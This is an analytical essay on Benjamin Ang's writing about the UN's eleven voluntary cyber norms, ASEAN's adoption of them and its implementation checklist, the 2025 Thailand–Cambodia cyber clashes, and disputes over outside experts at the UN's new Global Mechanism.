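# Benjamin Ang on international cyber norms, the UN process and ASEAN

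## Who Benjamin Ang is and what states have agreed about cyberspace

Benjamin Ang heads the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), a research centre at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He writes about which computer operations states should refrain from, what help they should give one another after a cyberattack, and how governments with few specialists can carry out what their diplomats have accepted. Much of this work concerns eleven norms that a United Nations group of experts recommended in 2015. In UN usage, a norm of responsible state behaviour is a shared expectation about what states should or should not do, which is voluntary and has no legal force. Ang has urged the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to adopt these norms and has spent years training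 the officials who would have to apply them.

### Ang's career and writings

Ang came to the subject from legal practice. His RSIS staff profile, *Benjamin Ang*, lists a law degree from the National University of Singapore, and an MBA and a master's in management information systems from Boston University. He argued commercial cases in court, ran IT at a large Singapore law firm, worked as in-house counsel for a software company and taught data privacy and computer misuse law at a polytechnic. At CENS he leads research on cyber norms, disinformation and foreign interference. He also oversees an RSIS team that studies emerging technologies, and is Co-Chief Data Officer of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

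He has taken part in the UN talks as an outside expert and teacher. He lectures at the UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship, a course for officials, and has testified to the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN negotiating body on the subject that was open to every member state. In July 2022 he and his CENS colleague Eugene EG Tan told the OEWG about their workshops for ASEAN delegates, which covered the meaning of the norms and a checklist for implementing them (CENS, *Remarks by the Centre of Excellence for National Security*, 2022). The United Nations and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency run some of these courses together. CENS calls itself independent, and RSIS commentaries carry a notice that the views are the authors' own, but Ang helps to deliver the programmes whose value he defends.

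Ang's main texts on cyber norms date from 2018 to 2026. In 2018 he published a survey of cybersecurity in Southeast Asia with Michael Raska and a short commentary, *Next Steps for Cyber Norms in ASEAN*. He published a handbook chapter on Singapore and ASEAN in 2020. He and Tan wrote *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace*, a thirty-page article in the *Baltic Yearbook of International Law* (2022), and a chapter on cyber diplomacy in Singapore and ASEAN (2025). Their *Unpacking the Upcoming Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) discusses the new permanent UN forum. Ang has written about AI governance mostly with another co-author, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano. They published a newspaper article in December 2023 that called for action against a global AI arms race, and *Soft but Ethical* (August 2025), a report on data protection and AI governance in ASEAN.

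### From expert groups to a permanent forum

UN documents use the term "information and communications technology" (ICT) where most people say "cyber". The subject has been on the UN's agenda since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. From 2004, the UN gave the work to six successive Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small bodies of specialists nominated by selected states. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count four that reached consensus, with reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

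The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with ICT. Its successor set out the eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The group's experts came from twenty states, including China, Russia and the United States. Malaysia was the only ASEAN member represented. The General Assembly then passed a resolution by consensus calling on all member states to let the report guide their use of ICT. This added a good deal to the norms' standing, because every government had now endorsed them, at least as guidance.

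The next group finished in 2017 without an agreed report. The General Assembly responded in 2018 by creating two bodies to work side by side. One was a sixth GGE, with experts from 25 states, this time including Indonesia and Singapore, and the other was the first OEWG. Gaurav Keerthi of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency said in *Statement by Mr Gaurav Keerthi* (2021) that having all 193 member states take part for the first time was a significant achievement in itself.

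The two parallel UN bodies, the OEWG and the GGE, avoided producing competing sets of rules. The OEWG adopted a consensus report in March 2021 that reaffirmed the existing framework, and the GGE followed with its own report in May. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) left the eleven norms unchanged and added several paragraphs of explanation to each.

A second OEWG, under a Singaporean chair, held eleven sessions between 2021 and 2025. Its members agreed on three annual progress reports and a final report at a time when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had soured almost every other negotiation. They also set up a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents and agreed on a permanent successor, commonly called the Global Mechanism.

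The Global Mechanism elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair at its organisational session in March 2026 and held its first substantive plenary in July. It works in five-year cycles. For four years it holds an annual plenary and meetings of two thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on capacity building. In the fifth year, a conference reviews how the mechanism is working. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

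Tan and Ang read the forum's permanence as a sign of impasse: states recognised that they would not settle their differences soon, so they gave themselves a place to keep talking. The oldest of those differences is whether voluntary norms are enough. At the July plenary the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Most states oppose a new treaty, Digital Watch reports, and some of them want to see the existing norms in practice before anyone writes more. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the forum decides by consensus, so any single state can block a decision. The 2015 norms therefore stay in place, largely because neither camp can impose its answer.

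### The four parts of the framework

Diplomats call the sum of these agreements the framework of responsible state behaviour. It has four parts: international law, norms, confidence-building measures and capacity building. (Dominioni and Persi Paoli count a shared understanding of threats as a fifth.)

International law is the binding part. States must respect one another's sovereignty, settle disputes peacefully, refrain from the threat or use of force and stay out of one another's internal affairs, including when they operate through computer networks. They must not use proxies, such as criminal gangs, to commit unlawful acts. States agree much less on how these rules apply in a given case. The 2021 experts noted that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies only in armed conflict, and they left open how and when its principles apply to ICT. Some states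 oppose any discussion of the subject, arguing that it would imply acceptance of armed conflict in cyberspace. The OEWG's final report of 2025 does not mention humanitarian law.

Confidence-building measures are practical steps that lower the risk of states misreading one another. With the contact directory, for example, a government that finds an intrusion in its power grid can look up whom to call in the country where the traffic seems to originate, and ask about it before making an accusation. Other measures include telling neighbours which infrastructure a state regards as critical and how it classifies the seriousness of an incident.

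Capacity building means training and support, and the rest of the framework depends on it. The 2015 experts warned that developing countries in particular might be unable to implement the norms until they acquired adequate capacity.

A norm differs from a legal duty in its wording and in the consequences of ignoring it. In the United Nations report of 2015, all eleven norms use "should", while the chapter on law uses "must" for obligations such as respect for sovereignty. A state that breaches a legal duty commits what lawyers call an internationally wrongful act, and the injured state can demand that it stop and make reparation. Ignoring a norm brings criticism and perhaps cooler relations, but gives nobody a legal claim against the state. The experts' case for norms was fairly modest. They said that norms express what the international community expects, set a standard and allow others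 to assess a state's activities and intentions against it.

The experts added that norms do not seek to limit or prohibit conduct that is otherwise consistent with international law. For example, the norm against attacks on critical infrastructure, probably the best known of the eleven, covers only a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Read strictly, it forbids nothing that was lawful before, but marks one kind of unlawful act as especially serious. Because governments disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace, they can also disagree about what this norm covers.

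### The eleven norms in plain words

Eight of the norms ask states to do something. They should:

- cooperate on measures that make the use of ICT more stable and secure, and prevent practices that they acknowledge to be harmful;
- weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of establishing who was behind it;
- exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICT;
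- respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks that come from their own territory;
- take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions;
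- encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities, and share the available remedies.

The other three ask for restraint. States should not:

- knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICT;
- conduct or knowingly support unlawful ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public;
- harm the information systems of another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with incidents as a fire brigade deals with fires, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

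The explanations in the 2021 United Nations report make several of these norms more workable and less demanding. Under the norm on territory, a government that learns of an attack passing through its networks should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. It is not expected to monitor all the traffic in the country. If it lacks the means to act, it may ask another state or a private company for help, and it is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack came from its territory. Under the norm on assistance, a state that receives a request should offer what help it reasonably can, but does not have to guarantee a result.

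Critical infrastructure has no fixed definition either. The 2021 experts gave health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples, and left each state to decide what counts. No inspectorate checks compliance, but states can choose to survey their own efforts and share the results.

Most items on the first list require institutions, such as a response team, a cybercrime law and an official who can be reached at night. Money and training can provide these. The second list mainly requires states that are able to attack to restrain themselves, and it is hard to see how training would bring that about. The norm on territory falls somewhere in between, since a government may fail to stop an attack because it is unable or unwilling to.

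### ASEAN and how it decides

ASEAN is the regional organisation of Southeast Asia. Five states founded it in 1967, and it has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus and commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. There is no routine majority vote. If consensus fails, the heads of state or government can decide how to proceed. A common position tends to go about as far as the most reluctant member will accept, and each government then carries it out at its own pace.

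Such an organisation would find it hard to produce a treaty on cyberspace. Voluntary norms are less demanding, since no parliament has to ratify them and no outside body rules on whether a member has kept them. In 2018 the ASEAN ministers responsible for cybersecurity accepted all eleven norms in principle.

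## Why Ang urged ASEAN to adopt the UN norms without waiting

The ministers accepted the eleven norms in Singapore on 19 September 2018, at the third ASEAN Ministerial Conference on Cybersecurity (AMCC). ASEAN's leaders had asked in April for a concrete list of voluntary norms that the region could work towards. In the chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2018), the ministers agreed "to subscribe in-principle" to the UN's list and to focus on building the capacity to implement it. That wording set no deadline and did not specify which steps a government should take.

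The ministers also called for a formal ASEAN mechanism to decide on questions of cyber diplomacy, policy and operations, which several ASEAN bodies had been handling separately. Singapore would propose a design for it to ASEAN's leaders, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Agree to Strengthen Cyber Coordination and Capacity-Building Efforts* (2018).

A month later, Ang discussed both decisions in RSIS's *Next Steps for Cyber Norms in ASEAN* (2018). He advised ASEAN to start work on the eleven norms immediately, whatever the UN did next, and advised Singapore to proceed with its proposal.

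### Ang's argument in 2018

Ang writes that most cyber conflicts and misunderstandings occur between neighbours, so regional organisations cannot wait for the UN's experts to finish. He gives no figures or examples. Raska and Ang (2018) had explained the danger more fully that May in *Cybersecurity in Southeast Asia*. An attacker can route an operation through computers in other countries, and many Southeast Asian governments cannot trace it back to its source. A government may then retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Raska and Ang also cite reports that OceanLotus, a hacking group with suspected links to the Vietnamese government, had broken into ASEAN's computers and compromised official websites in Laos, Cambodia and the Philippines.

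This description of the threat is incomplete. The Stimson Center's *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* (2026), a study of five ASEAN members, also covers espionage by suspected Chinese state groups against the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia, as well as North Korean and Russian hacking. An agreement among ASEAN members alone would not apply to any of this activity. If anything, this is a reason to prefer the UN's list to one ASEAN writes itself, although Ang does not say so. Experts from China and Russia helped to write the 2015 norms, so a Southeast Asian government can measure those states' conduct against a text they have endorsed.

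Ang then turns to the UN, where the GGE had broken up in 2017 without a report. He connects the failure to an old disagreement about what cyberspace is. He writes that the United States, Japan and Singapore see it as the technology, the hardware and software that give people access, while China and Russia see it as the content, what users say to one another. Under the first definition, a norm against attacks protects power stations and hospitals, but under the second, a foreign news article can count as an attack and a norm against interference can be used to justify censorship. Since states had not settled this disagreement, Ang doubted that the UN would reach consensus soon.

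Meanwhile, the G7, the Organization of American States and several independent commissions were working on their own norms. Ang thought ASEAN had enough to do without negotiating an ever-growing set, because its members differed so much in resources, priorities and experience. Raska and Ang counted only four members with a clearly defined cybersecurity agency. Myanmar's emergency response team had five people in 2017, according to Shashi Jayakumar, then head of CENS, in RSIS's *Cyber Security* (2019). A government with so few specialists can hardly send them to repeated negotiations. Ang proposed settling on the eleven norms and considering any additions later.

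Ang also saw an opportunity for ASEAN to shape cyber norms to fit its members' needs instead of waiting for larger states to dictate them. This is slightly at odds with the rest of his advice, since the text of the UN norms was already fixed and only one ASEAN member had sent an expert to the group that wrote it. ASEAN could now shape only how governments would carry them out.

### What the UN did next

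Ang underestimated the UN. The OEWG and a new GGE both reached consensus in the spring of 2021, about two and a half years after he wrote. His advice still held because both groups kept the eleven norms unchanged, so ASEAN had nothing to undo. This was partly luck, because Ang had allowed for additional norms, but ASEAN would have lost much of its early work if the list had been rewritten.

His explanation of the 2017 failure is also open to doubt, and he reported it only as something that people believed. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of think tanks, offers a different one in its *Memorandum No. 34* (2022), arguing that the experts failed largely because they tried to settle specific points of international law. Both explanations may be partly right, but CSCAP's fits later events better. States reached consensus in 2021 while leaving open both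 hard legal questions and the dispute over content. That dispute was still going on when CSCAP finished its memorandum, and the footnotes record the Russian members' request to replace "cyberspace" with "information space".

The same pattern held in 2025. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, the second OEWG's final report confirmed the place of the eleven norms. Some governments wanted to concentrate on implementing them, while others wanted to write more. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a compromise that softened the language on additional norms and kept a proposed UN checklist of practical actions for further discussion. ASEAN had published its own checklist five months earlier, so on this point, at least, it gained by not waiting.

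### Why ASEAN leaves the law vague

ASEAN has moved much less on international law. Its ministers agreed in 2018 that the law was essential for stability in cyberspace, but did not say what it required there. Tan and Ang (2022), in *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace*, treat this vagueness as deliberate. According to the abstract, ASEAN's leaders value mutual respect and non-interference and regard sovereignty as sacrosanct, but prefer not to define it because that leaves them more room in foreign and domestic policy.

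CSCAP mentions a legal dispute that helps show why that room matters. States disagree on whether sovereignty in cyberspace is a rule or only a principle. If it is a rule, a foreign agency may violate it just by breaking into a ministry's server, but if it is a principle, the break-in is unlawful only when it breaches something more specific, such as the ban on intervention. A government that adopts neither reading can judge each case separately. One that treats sovereignty as a rule may have to decide whether to accuse a major trading partner each time it finds a spy in its network, and it also limits what its own agencies can do abroad.

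Tan and Ang also object to judging ASEAN by the standard of the European Union. They argue that EU members have integrated their laws and share a cultural heritage, a common language and similar economic and security problems, whereas ASEAN is based mainly on geography and mutual benefit. The claim about a common language is odd, since the EU has 24 official languages. The legal contrast is sounder, since ASEAN has no court with powers like those of the EU court.

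However, the African Union is hardly more uniform than ASEAN, and it adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace in January 2024. Bich Tran, a research fellow at Ang's own school, suggests in RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) that ASEAN could do the same. Diversity alone therefore cannot explain why ASEAN has no common position. The preference for flexibility that Tan and Ang describe is a better explanation, and the Stimson Center's interviews partly support it. Some officials fear that publishing a legal position would look like siding with a Western style of internet governance. But the interviews also showed that ministries do not trust one another and that often no single agency is responsible for coordinating them, so some of the ambiguity may come from a failure to organise rather than from strategy.

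According to the Stimson Center, policymakers and scholars in the region increasingly think that a published position deters attackers, because other states then know what the government will treat as a violation. Tran reports that Singapore and Thailand were the only ASEAN members to have issued one by November 2025.

### From eleven norms to a checklist

Ang had written that the new ASEAN mechanism should not be delayed, but it took two years. The ASEAN Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee first met on 5 November 2020, chaired by Laos. According to ASEAN (2023), it coordinates policy but leaves the existing ASEAN bodies in charge of their own fields. That is a smaller role than the ministers had described, which was to make decisions.

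Work on the norms began with a chart that AMCC members drew up in 2019, which Cybil Portal's *Norms Implementation Checklist Workshops* names as the basis for what followed. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and UNODA started the checklist project in 2020, and officials developed the checklist in workshops. Singapore and Malaysia, which jointly lead ASEAN's work on the norms, held a final drafting workshop in August 2024. Ministers received the finished checklist that October, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024).

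The ASEAN Norms Implementation Checklist, which ASEAN (2025) published in February, suggests steps in five areas (policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy) and relevant training for each of the eleven norms. It indicates which agencies should review each area, so that a justice ministry, for example, can find its tasks. Governments choose which steps to take according to their priorities and capacity.

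For the norm against letting others misuse a state's territory, for example, the checklist suggests that a government write a policy on such misuse, appoint a national response team, train police and lawyers, and open channels for complaints from other states. If an attack occurs, the affected state notifies the state it seems to come from. That state acknowledges the message, which does not mean accepting the accusation, and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether anyone has committed an internationally wrongful act. These steps are much more useful to a small foreign ministry than the one-sentence norm.

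ASEAN states have adopted the norms unevenly. In the five countries the Stimson Center studied (Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam), laws and strategies widely cover critical infrastructure, the misuse of territory and cooperation against cybercrime, but they cover the norm on human rights less well. The Philippines, an exception, told researchers that human rights was among its priorities, but that it needed more capacity to protect its critical infrastructure and answer other states' requests for help. Thailand was reviewing its action plan to take account of the checklist. Malaysia, as ASEAN's chair in 2025, began a regional action plan to guide the ASEAN bodies involved. It also called the checklist a living document and said that new norms could develop alongside the existing ones, which is roughly the order of work Ang had proposed.

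The most visible failure is the scam industry. Criminal groups run online fraud from compounds in several ASEAN countries, and Tran cites allegations that local officials take money to ignore them. The UN's drugs and crime office, quoted by the Stimson Center, estimated that networks targeting East and Southeast Asia took between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Tran regards the compounds as violations of the norm on territory. Read strictly, that norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which only states can commit, so the norm on cooperation against crime may fit better. Under either norm, a checklist does little where officials profit from the scams.

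### Laws on information control

Jayakumar raised an early objection to the hope that ASEAN might take a common position. He argued that governments that fear false news and dissent may come to treat cybersecurity as control over information. He pointed to Vietnam's cybersecurity law, in force since January 2019, which bans people from spreading "anti-state" information online, and to a Thai bill that would let the authorities seize data and equipment. He thought such governments might prefer the Russian-sponsored OEWG to the GGE. The dispute over technology and content therefore divides ASEAN members as well as the great powers.

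Ang and Raska also wrote that information conflicts, in which states use online messages to mislead and divide a population, caused even greater concern than hacking. A government that agrees has a security reason to care about content, so Ang's 2018 commentary may divide the two camps too sharply.

Events since then partly answer the objection. The OEWG kept the same eleven norms, most of which deal with infrastructure, incidents and assistance. Vietnam and Singapore can cooperate on a power grid while disagreeing about what citizens may post. This answer does not cover the norm on human rights. ASEAN members have accepted that norm although some of their own laws contradict it, and ASEAN's procedure does not require them to explain the difference.

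### Norms without consequences

Gatra Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes the broader complaint in APLN's *After the Checklist* that norms describe how states should behave but don't specify what happens when they do not. Priyandita considers the checklist a real achievement, but worries that it will become an annual box-ticking exercise and that knowledge of the norms has not spread from cyber agencies to defence ministries and the operators of critical infrastructure. ASEAN also has no shared way to establish that a state has broken a norm.

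Priyandita's remedy is collective attribution, in which several governments jointly work out who carried out an attack. Whichever members were willing would begin by pooling forensic skills and agreeing on standards of evidence, and would apply these first to criminals and proxies. The Stimson Center's findings on five countries suggest that this is a long way off. Experts in one country, which the Center does not name, favour quiet diplomacy after an attack. Another country publishes technical warnings without naming a state, even when the evidence leads to servers abroad.

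Ang could answer that a treaty would not fix this. Tan and Ang wrote in March 2026 that states were unlikely to curb their military use of cyber operations "even in violation of international law". If binding rules do not restrain states, the voluntary status of the norms cannot be the main problem. That seems right, but Ang would then have to concede that norms of restraint will probably have the least effect where the stakes are highest.

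The technical half of Priyandita's proposal is easier to combine with Ang's position than public blame is. In 2018, Raska and Ang worried about governments retaliating against the wrong neighbour, and shared forensic work would reduce that risk even without a joint accusation. Public blame would require members to give up some of the ambiguity that, according to Tan and Ang, they value.

### The Thailand–Cambodia conflict

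Hackers took part in the 2025 conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members. The Record's *Pro-Cambodian hacktivists launch attacks on Thai government sites amid border dispute* reported that, after a Cambodian soldier died in a skirmish on 28 May, a Cambodian group called AnonSecKh claimed at least 73 attacks on Thai organisations within two weeks. These were mostly denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Surachanee Sriyai, in Fulcrum's *The Thai-Cambodian War of Cyber Attrition*, calculates that about 30 per cent hit government websites and 26 per cent military ones. A Thai group allegedly retaliated by attacking nearly all of the Cambodian government's online systems, and another group leaked 800 gigabytes of data on Cambodian officials.

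Open fighting in July lasted five days, killed more than 40 people and drove more than 300,000 from their homes. The online attacks continued after the ceasefire, according to The Star's *Thai-Cambodian cyber warriors battle on despite truce* (2025). Thai officials counted more than 500 million instances of online attacks in a few days, but such totals may count individual requests and are a poor guide to damage. The ground war resumed on 7 December and stopped with a second ceasefire on 27 December, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*.

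Both governments had accepted the eleven norms and had recently been reminded of them. The checklist was three months old when the attacks began, and Thailand chaired ASEAN's coordinating committee that year, with implementing the norms on its agenda.

Yet it is difficult to say that either government broke a norm. Modern Diplomacy's *Cyber Clashes Between Cambodia and Thailand Threaten ASEAN Stability* (2025) notes that state-backed operations are hard to distinguish from those of nationalist hackers acting alone. If the hackers acted alone, their governments did not conduct the attacks, and whether the governments broke the norm on territory depends only on what they knew and whether they took reasonable steps. The norms are weakest when hackers share their state's aims but the government can deny involvement, which Sriyai argues was the case here.

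The checklist's procedure for notifying the other state also fit the situation poorly, because it depends on both governments being willing to exchange technical evidence. Sriyai points out that a conflict can undermine such exchanges just when states need them, and that the checklist does not cover how members should behave online during disputes with each other. It also has no means of verification. She recommends that ASEAN's regional emergency response team, which opened its premises in Singapore in 2024, develop voluntary protocols for sharing information and perhaps coordinated statements on who was responsible.

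The conflict supports Ang's claim that neighbours are a likely source of trouble, even if Sriyai calls cyberattacks between Southeast Asian countries rare. It is unclear whether Ang would accept it as evidence against the norms. When he and Tan listed conflicts involving offensive cyber operations in March 2026, they named Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran, but not Thailand and Cambodia. They wrote that such operations are part of some states' wider disregard for the law on sovereignty and the use of force. On that view, voluntary cyber norms would not have restrained two governments that were shelling each other's territory. The Stimson Center describes the cyber incidents as limited in scale, but this does not show whether the norms restrained anyone or the hackers lacked the means to do worse.

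## Training, confidence-building and outside experts: where Ang expects progress

Three days before the Global Mechanism first met, Tan and Ang predicted that its progress would be "painfully incremental, if any", especially on international law and norms. They expected more from capacity building and confidence-building measures, because many governments that disagree about the law are still willing to train together and exchange information. They write that capacity building had also been the easiest part of the framework to advance in the second OEWG, because states differ so much in their skills.

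States' positions support this. At the OEWG's last session in July 2025, a group that included China, Iran and Russia called for legally binding agreements but also backed a thematic group on capacity building, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). The Pacific Islands Forum, which disagreed with that group on several issues, called capacity building the foundation of the whole framework. A year later Russia proposed that the UN hold cyber exercises for developing countries, NAMIB reports.

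However, a government can praise training without paying for it or giving up any operation it wants to carry out.

### Singapore's investment

Singapore has paid for a good deal of the training in Southeast Asia. Ang and Tan describe its programmes in *Cyber Diplomacy in Singapore and ASEAN* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on cyber diplomacy. When Singapore began hosting the AMCC in 2016, most ASEAN states had no minister or agency specifically responsible for cybersecurity. Singapore let them send more than one minister until they had decided who was in charge.

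The ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence, which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency manages, teaches international law, cyber strategy and norms, trains emergency response teams, and runs virtual exercises. It also hosts the UN-Singapore Cyber Programme workshops that contributed to ASEAN's checklist. In 2023 Singapore extended its S$30 million (about US$23 million) commitment to cyber capacity building to 2026, and opened another set of courses to officials from all countries.

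The UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship, which began in September 2022, runs twice a year for diplomats and senior cybersecurity officials from UN member states. Ang and Tan say only that "scores" have taken part. They consider it a confidence-building measure as well as training, because officials who have taken a course together know whom to contact later.

Singapore also chaired the 2021–2025 OEWG, through its UN ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. He had to intervene several times to stop delegations from using meetings on cyberspace to condemn each other over Ukraine. By July 2025 the group had agreed on eight global confidence-building measures and held the first global roundtable on capacity building. More than 115 states, about 60 per cent of the UN's membership, had joined its contact directory.

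Ang and Tan openly call Singapore's foreign policy largely realist and say that it uses international organisations to gain more influence than its size would give it. Singapore also has to balance a security partnership with the United States against its trade with China. None of this makes the courses worse, but a government that distrusts Singapore's partners may reasonably ask whose interpretation of the law its officials will learn.

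### What the trainers told the UN

Ang and Tan twice reported to the OEWG on what they had learned from teaching. In July 2022 they said that many delegates took the material home and, when they returned in later years, could report progress by themselves and their institutions (CENS). They also recommended using teachers from different fields, because academics can supply a framework that turns out to be technically unworkable, while engineers may overlook public or private interests. They asked for neutral programmes that would keep politics out of training.

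In Ang and Tan's remarks of March 2023, CENS said that participants learned best from detailed technical case studies that outside experts presented in an academic manner, without blaming any state. Ang and Tan thought outsiders could also lead discussions of questions that diplomats find awkward, such as when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force or whether the world needs a binding treaty. They suggested that outsiders help governments draft position papers on international law.

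This is useful testimony, but Ang and Tan were describing courses that CENS helps to teach. They gave no figures and did not compare the results with states that had sent nobody. Delegates who return every year also probably have governments that take the subject seriously, so their progress may owe as much to those governments as to the courses.

Position papers offer a rough independent check on whether training works. Only Singapore and Thailand had published one by late 2025, so training has evidently not been enough to overcome the region's reluctance to commit itself on the law. It may have helped more with response teams and legislation, where governments have fewer reasons to hold back, but Ang and Tan's remarks do not show whether it has.

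### The eight confidence-building measures

The OEWG's eight measures are voluntary. They ask states to:

1. name contact points for the global directory, and use it;
2. keep consulting one another, in pairs, in regions and globally;
3. share national strategies, policies, laws and good practice;
4. develop confidence-building measures together and practise them;
5. exchange information on partnerships that strengthen states' capacity;
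6. hold regular seminars, workshops and training courses;
7. exchange information and good practice on protecting critical infrastructure;
8. strengthen cooperation between governments and companies.

Only the directory is for use during a crisis. The other measures build familiarity beforehand, and several are hard to distinguish from capacity building, which helps explain why Tan and Ang treat it together with confidence-building.

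### A power cut traced to a neighbour

In a hypothetical case, a power company in an ASEAN state loses control of several substations and half a city goes dark. Its engineers trace the commands to servers in a neighbouring member state but cannot tell who rented them. It could be a criminal gang, the neighbour's intelligence service or somebody on another continent.

Under the norms, the first government should weigh all the relevant information before it blames anyone. If that government asks for help, the neighbour should respond to any appropriate request and take reasonable steps to end the activity on its own territory. States can list a technical contact in the directory, typically in the national response team, and a diplomatic one, typically in the foreign ministry. The engineers can send the servers' addresses and the times of the commands, while the diplomats make clear that they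 are asking for help, not accusing the neighbour.

The directory does not list the hosting company that owns the servers or the police officer who can order the company to preserve its records, so someone in the neighbouring state has to know whom to call and what to ask for.

Now suppose the neighbour's response team has only a handful of staff, none of whom has dealt with an attack on industrial equipment. The message may sit unread until morning. The team may then find it has no legal power to demand the records, or it may ask for the wrong ones. Meanwhile, the hosting company's system automatically deletes old records and the attackers move to servers elsewhere.

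The neighbour may have done all that its capacity allowed, so it has not necessarily ignored a norm. Even asking for outside help requires someone who understands the problem. The first government hears nothing, so it cannot tell whether the neighbour lacks capacity or is protecting the attackers.

Training would make the records more likely to survive. It would also make bad faith easier to recognise, since a government with a competent team cannot convincingly claim it was unable to act. But if the neighbour ordered the attack, a better-trained team might just produce a more plausible excuse.

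The eight measures also do not deal specifically with the period after a war. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, raised this at the Global Mechanism's July 2026 session, according to the United Nations' transcript of the stakeholder segment. It said that no ceasefire or peace agreement had ever had to take cyberspace into account, and urged states to develop confidence-building measures for this purpose. A ceasefire in cyberspace is hard to monitor because observers can count guns and follow troops but cannot watch computer code. The proposal matters to ASEAN because Thai and Cambodian hackers kept up their attacks after the ceasefire of July 2025.

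### How one state can shut out an expert

Tan and Ang want companies, universities and think tanks to do much of this practical work, and most states welcome advice from such groups. But a few governments regard the UN talks as a matter for states alone. Tan and Ang write that these governments vetoed many organisations that could have contributed technical or legal knowledge during the second OEWG. CENS was accredited, but found that many delegations were absent during the short time set aside for outsiders to speak.

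The Global Mechanism kept the veto that lets any state block an outside organisation's accreditation. Under UNODA's published rules, an organisation is accredited for a five-year cycle if no state objects. It may then attend the plenaries and speak in a dedicated session, but has no part in decisions. A state that objects must inform the chair but need not give reasons. The chair then consults the states concerned, and can propose admitting the organisation anyway only if there is consensus to do so, which the objecting state can also block.

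In the first round, in spring 2026, objections kept out 50 of 92 applicants, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that were among the 50. The EU put the number of applicants at 70, as did NAIIS (2026), a Russian association (NAMIB in Russian) that was itself accredited. The lower figure may leave out organisations that already have consultative status at the UN, to which slightly different rules apply.

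The chair, Egriselda López, told delegates in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) that she had approached the eight objecting states, but none had changed its position. The excluded bodies included the EU Institute for Security Studies, which has run training and published research on these talks, and a centre for international law at the University of Łódź in Poland. Britain said six of the organisations Russia blocked had been accredited to the OEWG.

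Small states have the most to lose when outside organisations are vetoed. Kiribati told the session that it has few experts and often depends on the organisations that are excluded. New Zealand made a similar point about its size and distance from the centres of expertise. Large states can consult their own companies and universities, so the veto widens the gap in expertise between large and small states, which capacity building is meant to reduce.

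### The case for keeping the forum to governments

The objecting states answer that they are using their right to object under rules adopted by consensus. Those rules also require outside participants to stay technical and apolitical. Russia said the organisations it refused did not meet this standard because they baselessly blamed states for cyberattacks or spread propaganda against them. Nicaragua argued that a group that campaigns against particular governments can hardly advise all governments impartially. Governments, unlike think tanks, will also have to answer for whatever the forum agrees.

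This concern has some merit. EU Cyber Direct, which favours wider participation, warns that most of the outside expertise is likely to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America. The United States told the session that private Western companies had created cyberspace and that their belief in freedom might be the heart of the problem. A government that already suspects these experts of serving a Western agenda would take both as confirmation.

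The EU has used the veto too. It objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company whose parent group is under EU sanctions, and Russia complained that its own organisations had been shut out. However, the EU blocked one applicant and published its reasons, while Russia blocked 43 and gave a general explanation only after other delegations protested. Poland replied that the description did not fit the centre in Łódź. Russia's appeal to the rules is only partly convincing, since they also ask states to use objections judiciously and in a spirit of inclusivity.

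China argued more carefully, saying that it supports outside organisations' participation in principle and that the same accreditation rules should apply in the plenary and the two thematic groups. It argued that looser rules in the groups would give states less confidence in their conclusions, and that the groups could end up as little more than workshops. Iran wanted even the technical experts who brief the groups to come only from accredited organisations. Canada, Britain and others replied that the groups are informal and that the veto covers only plenaries and review conferences.

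The dispute weakens Tan and Ang's forecast somewhat. If China and Iran prevail, a single government could keep an experienced trainer out of the thematic group on capacity building, where Tan and Ang expect the most progress.

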